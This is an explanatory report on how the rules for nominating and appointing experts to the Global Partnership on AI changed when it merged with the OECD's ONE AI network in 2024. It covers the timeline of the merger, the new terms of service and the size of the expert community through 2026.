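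Seven people on the 2023 list were labelled with places outside GPAI's membership: Antigua and Barbuda, Colombia, Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Switzerland and Taiwan. The rules allowed this. Most of the seven probably nominated themselves, but a Member could also have nominated them. The person listed under Egypt, which had no seat on GPAI's Council, was Golestan "Sally" Radwan, an adviser to the country's minister for AI.

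## How the 2024 merger with the OECD changed nominations

In July 2024 GPAI combined its work with the OECD's, and its expert group merged with ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI experts. Member governments could still nominate people, but the new rules no longer included the limit of three nominees per Member, the three-year term or the right of specialists to nominate themselves.

### Why the old arrangement ended

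The OECD hosted GPAI's Secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that ran until December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a new agreement in 2023 but failed, according to GPAI's concept note for the merger. They extended the hosting by six months, to 30 June 2024, to give themselves time to find a lasting model.

It is unclear why the talks broke down. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary in favour of the merger, describes problems dating from GPAI's start. The centres in Montréal and Paris organised the substantive work, so other Members felt that Canada and France were in control. Those Members also struggled to help pay for the working groups, because governments can rarely fund another government's centre. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries wanted them to produce practical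 tools.

According to Brookings, this confusion frustrated the experts and led to a lack of useful results. The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* lists a dozen publications by that group from 2022 alone, so quantity can hardly have been the problem.

As late as December 2023, ministers reaffirmed GPAI's "independent and unique identity". They also agreed to set up a small working group on its future, and the decision to integrate followed within months:

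- From January to May 2024, the working group, which at first had 18 Members, met five times.
- On 7 March, it gave the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Council chose the partnership.
- On 4 June, the Council approved a detailed proposal on condition that it clarified the role of the three expert centres. One Member then asked for further changes on budget oversight and the equal standing of all Members.
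- On 26 June, the Council approved the final concept note and sent it to the ministers, who had until 28 June to comment.
- On 3 and 4 July, ministers met in New Delhi and announced the partnership.

The ministers had two days to object, instead of the two weeks Members normally had under the 2022 rules. The deadline was probably short because their officials had already discussed earlier drafts and the hosting arrangement was about to expire.

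India chaired GPAI at the time of the merger. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid to make* (2024) reported that India's IT ministry had negotiated for six months and wanted to avoid duplication between AI bodies. The OECD (2024) announced that the new partnership had 44 member countries and would pool the two expert networks. Sixteen of those countries had never belonged to GPAI, so they had never been able to nominate a GPAI Expert.

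### The concept note's rules for experts

In their New Delhi declaration, GPAI ministers (2024) promised to merge the MEG and ONE AI into "a single expert community". Under the concept note attached to the declaration, Members would nominate experts at any time of year, as the work programme required. The Secretariat could also invite people itself, to broaden the range of disciplines, sectors and regions or to improve the gender balance. GPAI did not plan to limit how long an expert could participate.

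The note set no number of nominees per Member and no overall cap, and it did not specify who would accept or reject nominees. It also provided no route for self-nomination, though a specialist could presumably still write to the Secretariat to ask for an invitation.

Experts lost their votes on the Steering Committee, and with them the power to block a government's nominee. The Steering Group that replaced the committee included the working groups' co-chairs, but it only prepared decisions for the Plenary, the partnership's main working body. The co-chairs were observers in the Plenary and had no vote.

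Governments could also designate national AI institutes, meaning public research organisations or private non-profit institutes with significant AI research. Home countries would fund these institutes, which could host projects in their regions with help from the three centres. This let a government bring in a whole institution without picking one of its researchers. It is unclear how many governments used the option.

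### How a ONE AI nomination worked

On 17 July 2024, two weeks after the summit, the OECD (2024) published terms of reference for participants in ONE AI. They answered most of the questions the concept note had left open, though the OECD had written them for its own network, not for the merged community. Under these terms, the OECD handled a nomination as follows:

1. A delegate from a government or a recognised stakeholder group emailed the OECD, named the expert group concerned and described the candidate's qualifications and experience.
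2. The Secretariat passed these details to the co-chairs of that expert group.
3. The co-chairs decided whether to invite the candidate.
4. At the end of each year, the co-chairs and the Secretariat decided whether to renew the expert's place. They considered the expert's interest and attendance and the skills the group needed. The delegation could recommend renewal or propose someone else.

| | GPAI, from November 2022 | Concept note, June 2024 | ONE AI terms, July 2024 |
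|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Members, or the experts themselves | Members | Governments, the European Commission and four stakeholder groups |
| How many | Three per Member; in total, six times the number of Members | No number given | Two full members per OECD country in each expert group, sometimes with extra observers |
| Who appoints | Executive Council | Not specified | Co-chairs of the expert group |
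| Length of service | Three years, renewable | No time limit envisaged | One year, renewable |
| Route for outsiders | Self-nomination | Invitation from the Secretariat | Invitation from the co-chairs or the Secretariat |

The limit of two applied to each expert group separately. ONE AI had six groups in June 2024, so an OECD country could fill up to 12 places as full members, compared with three nominees in the old GPAI. Observers had nearly the same standing as members, who had priority only when there was too little room at a meeting.

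The one-year term does not strictly contradict the concept note, since an expert could stay indefinitely if the co-chairs kept renewing the place, but it made experts easier to replace. The Secretariat had considerable influence over who stayed because it also selected the co-chairs, after consulting member countries and experts, whereas GPAI's working groups had chosen their own.

The terms fit less well with GPAI's promise that all Members would take part on an equal footing. OECD countries could nominate two experts per group, while partner countries outside the OECD first needed an invitation to nominate. Six GPAI Members were not in the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Read literally, the terms gave India a weaker right to nominate than Iceland, which had never belonged to the old GPAI. The OECD may not have applied the terms this way after the merger, but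 it still links to them on the web page for its working party on AI governance, where it names its members and partner countries as the governments that nominate experts.

ONE AI also tied a place more closely to a person's job. Experts had to report a change of job to the OECD and to whoever had nominated them, and the nominator could then propose a replacement. Under these terms, Jack Clark's nominator could have proposed someone else when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. An expert with a conflict of interest could send a temporary substitute, which suggests that experts did not serve purely as individuals. The OECD still expected them to use their own judgement, whatever the interests of the organisation behind their appointment.

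### What happened to the working groups

GPAI planned to write to everyone in both networks about the merger and to restart the working groups in September 2024. The Secretariat was to look for gaps and overlaps between GPAI's four groups and ONE AI's six. It is unclear what the Secretariat concluded.

The four groups meanwhile continued their existing projects. GPAI lists six projects that the Responsible AI group pursued in 2024 "under the previous governance", and most of that year's reports came out in November. The Data Governance group's last two reports, on AI safety, followed in March and June 2025. The OECD archived the groups' reports with a disclaimer that neither OECD nor GPAI members had approved them.

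The OECD's web pages do not reliably show who stayed on after the merger. Its undated page on the Data Governance group lists 29 experts and two observers, including Alison Gillwald, who was not on GPAI's November 2023 list. The OECD's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation* page lists both co-chairs twice and still includes Inma Martínez and Robert Kroplewski, who were on GPAI's 2022 list. These are probably old GPAI lists that nobody has updated since.

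Some people had roles in both GPAI and the OECD's expert groups. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024), a company's account of the partnership's plenary in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024, names Francesca Rossi and Stuart Russell as chairs of the OECD's group on AI futures. Both had served in the old GPAI. According to the OECD (2025), the group reviewed its first year at a meeting that month, so both may well have chaired it before the merger.

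### The expert community in 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, GPAI ministers meeting in Belgrade confirmed that the new partnership's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" (GPAI 2024). The partnership still had 44 members, according to the record of that Council meeting (GPAI 2025). Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the European Union (GPAI 2026). This was well short of the 65 countries India had hoped to reach a year earlier, according to Firstpost.

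The expert community now has more than 500 people, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. That is over three times the size of the MEG in 2023, but much of the difference must come from adding ONE AI's existing experts. The OECD does not break the figure down by nominator, so the share of government nominees is unknown.

A country that wants to join must now show that it has "the capacity to nominate experts with sufficient knowledge of AI-related issues". It must also adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show an active role in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights, and keep meeting all these conditions after it joins. Before the merger, GPAI considered the expertise available in an applicant's region, whereas the current condition concerns what the government itself can do. The OECD sets no minimum number of experts or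 test of their knowledge. Existing members see the application form and decide by consensus, so in practice they judge whether the capacity is sufficient.

New members also pay less, at EUR 20,000 a year compared with the EUR 54,000 that GPAI Members had been contributing to the Secretariat. The lower dues may enable poorer countries to join and so nominate experts.

### Gains and costs

The clearest gain was flexibility, because a government could nominate a specialist when work on a new subject began, without waiting for one of its three places to become free. The OECD also asked experts for less time, at least two and a half hours a month compared with six to eight in the old GPAI.

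The Secretariat could also invite people itself to correct an unbalanced group, which GPAI's Steering Committee could not do. Trade unions, which had very few experts in the MEG, probably benefited most from the new rules, because their OECD committee could nominate two people to each ONE AI group. Business, civil society and internet specialists had the same right through their own committees.

The merger was also supposed to reduce duplication, and governments no longer had to supply experts to two organisations. It is less certain how far the groups combined, since in 2026 the OECD still listed "Data Governance" and "AI, Data & Privacy" as separate subjects on its website.

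Independent specialists had the most to lose because they could no longer apply on their own and needed the support of a government, a stakeholder committee, a co-chair or the Secretariat. This favours people who are already well connected. The practical effect is hard to judge because the success rate of the old open route is unknown.

Choosing the right nominee became less important to governments because experts no longer had the final say on reports. Under the concept note, the Secretariat drafted documents in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary had to approve them by consensus before publication, so a government that disliked a draft could now hold it up directly. Experts could still publish their own work under a related brand after giving Members three weeks to comment, but without funding from the partnership's budget.

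Most published opinions of the merger are favourable, but they hardly touch on nominations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that Australia supported the partnership in New Delhi. At the February 2026 Council meeting, ministers praised its success in linking research with policy, although this comes from a joint summary by the meeting's chairs, which is unlikely to dwell on complaints. Brookings expected the merger to give Members more influence and a steadier budget. It also warned that AI experts are busy and need to know what role they will have and what difference they will make.
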